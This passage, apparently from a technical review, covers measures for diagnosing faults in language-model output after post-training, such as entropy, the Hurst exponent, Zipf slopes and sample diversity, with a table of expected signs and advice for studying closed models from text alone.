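Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more efficient, because variation that affects both models equally cancels out. Twenty-six prompts with one text from each model are enough if the two models' exponents have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Measuring how much answers to the same prompt differ still requires many samples per prompt.

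### Faults and their expected signs

A single measure rarely identifies a fault, but combining several can narrow the possibilities. In the table, E marks signs supported by an experiment or direct measurement, and R marks signs based on reasoning.

| Fault | Rises | Falls | Changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sharpening | Log loss on human text (E) | Entropy per token (E); diversity across samples (E) | The model's ranking of candidate tokens in a given context (R) |
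| Selection of a template | Phrases shared between answers (R) | Entropy of whole answers (R) | Log loss per token on long human texts (R); entropy after a human opening (R) |
| Repetition loops | Hurst exponent (E); repeated passages within a text (R) | Average surprisal (E); vocabulary growth (E) | Log loss on human text (R) |
| Loss of rare words | Steepness of the Zipf slope for rare words (R) | Vocabulary size (E) | Hurst exponent (R) |
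| Error accumulation | Entropy along the output (E) | Compressibility late in the output (R) | Log loss along human text (E) |
| Similar answers across samples | Phrases shared between answers (E) | Embedding distance between answers (E) | Entropy per token in long answers (R); Hurst exponent (R) |

Cao and colleagues' experiments support most of the E entries for sharpening and error accumulation, and the temperature benchmark supports the E entry for diversity. The loop entry for the Hurst exponent comes from Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, and the one for surprisal comes from Du and Tanaka-Ishii. Massaro cites an extreme case of stalled vocabulary from human literature, Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, which uses 166 different words in its first half and no new ones in its second. The E entries for similar answers come from Li and colleagues and from Karouzos and colleagues.

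The row for rare words is the least certain. Massaro found fewer different words in model text than in human text of similar size, but *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that model-written texts used rarer and more varied words than human texts, even though their average surprisal was 6.51 per cent lower. Low surprisal is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped using rare words.

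Several faults can occur together, and their effects can cancel or look alike. For example, sharpening and reduced error accumulation both lower average entropy. Plotting entropy by token position helps separate them, because sharpening should lower entropy from the first token, while reduced error accumulation should lower it most at later positions.

Researchers can test whether scores change in the expected direction by planting faults in the base model's text, such as repeating a paragraph or replacing rare words with common ones. Khoriaty and colleagues tried something similar with artificial sets of answers. They expected a set with several coherent kinds of answer to score higher than a scrambled version. It did with GPT-2 as the scoring model (0.26 against 0.19), but not with Qwen2.5-3B (0.19 against 0.29). They suggest that the stronger model detected the templates shared by the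 scrambled answers. The direction of the change can therefore depend on the scoring model, so a study should check its results with more than one.

### When only text is available

A researcher without access to a closed model's base version or token probabilities can still collect many answers to fixed prompts and measure compression, repeated passages, word frequencies and diversity across samples. The researcher can also use an open model to compute the surprisals needed for the Hurst exponent or for Khoriaty and colleagues' score. If the service lets users set the temperature, the researcher can run the temperature control too, though hidden instructions or truncation may affect every sample.

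Such tests can show that a model's text differs from human text, including over long distances, as Tanaka-Ishii did for stories by GPT models. *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation* (2026) compares human and model texts written from identical prompts, measuring how much the average meaning changes between neighbouring stretches of text. The two were almost indistinguishable from one sentence to the next, but as the stretches grew longer, model text departed from this short-range pattern sooner. The length at which this happened also varied strongly with genre, so the human baseline has to match the prompts closely.

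Without the base model, such tests cannot attribute the difference to post-training. Comparing two releases of a closed model doesn't solve this, since their pre-training may differ too. A researcher could run the same text-only measures on an open family, such as OLMo 2, to see which change between its base and tuned versions. Post-training becomes a more plausible cause if the closed model's text differs from human text in a way that the open tuned model's text also does, but the open base model's text does not. The evidence would still be indirect, because the two developers may have used different data and methods.
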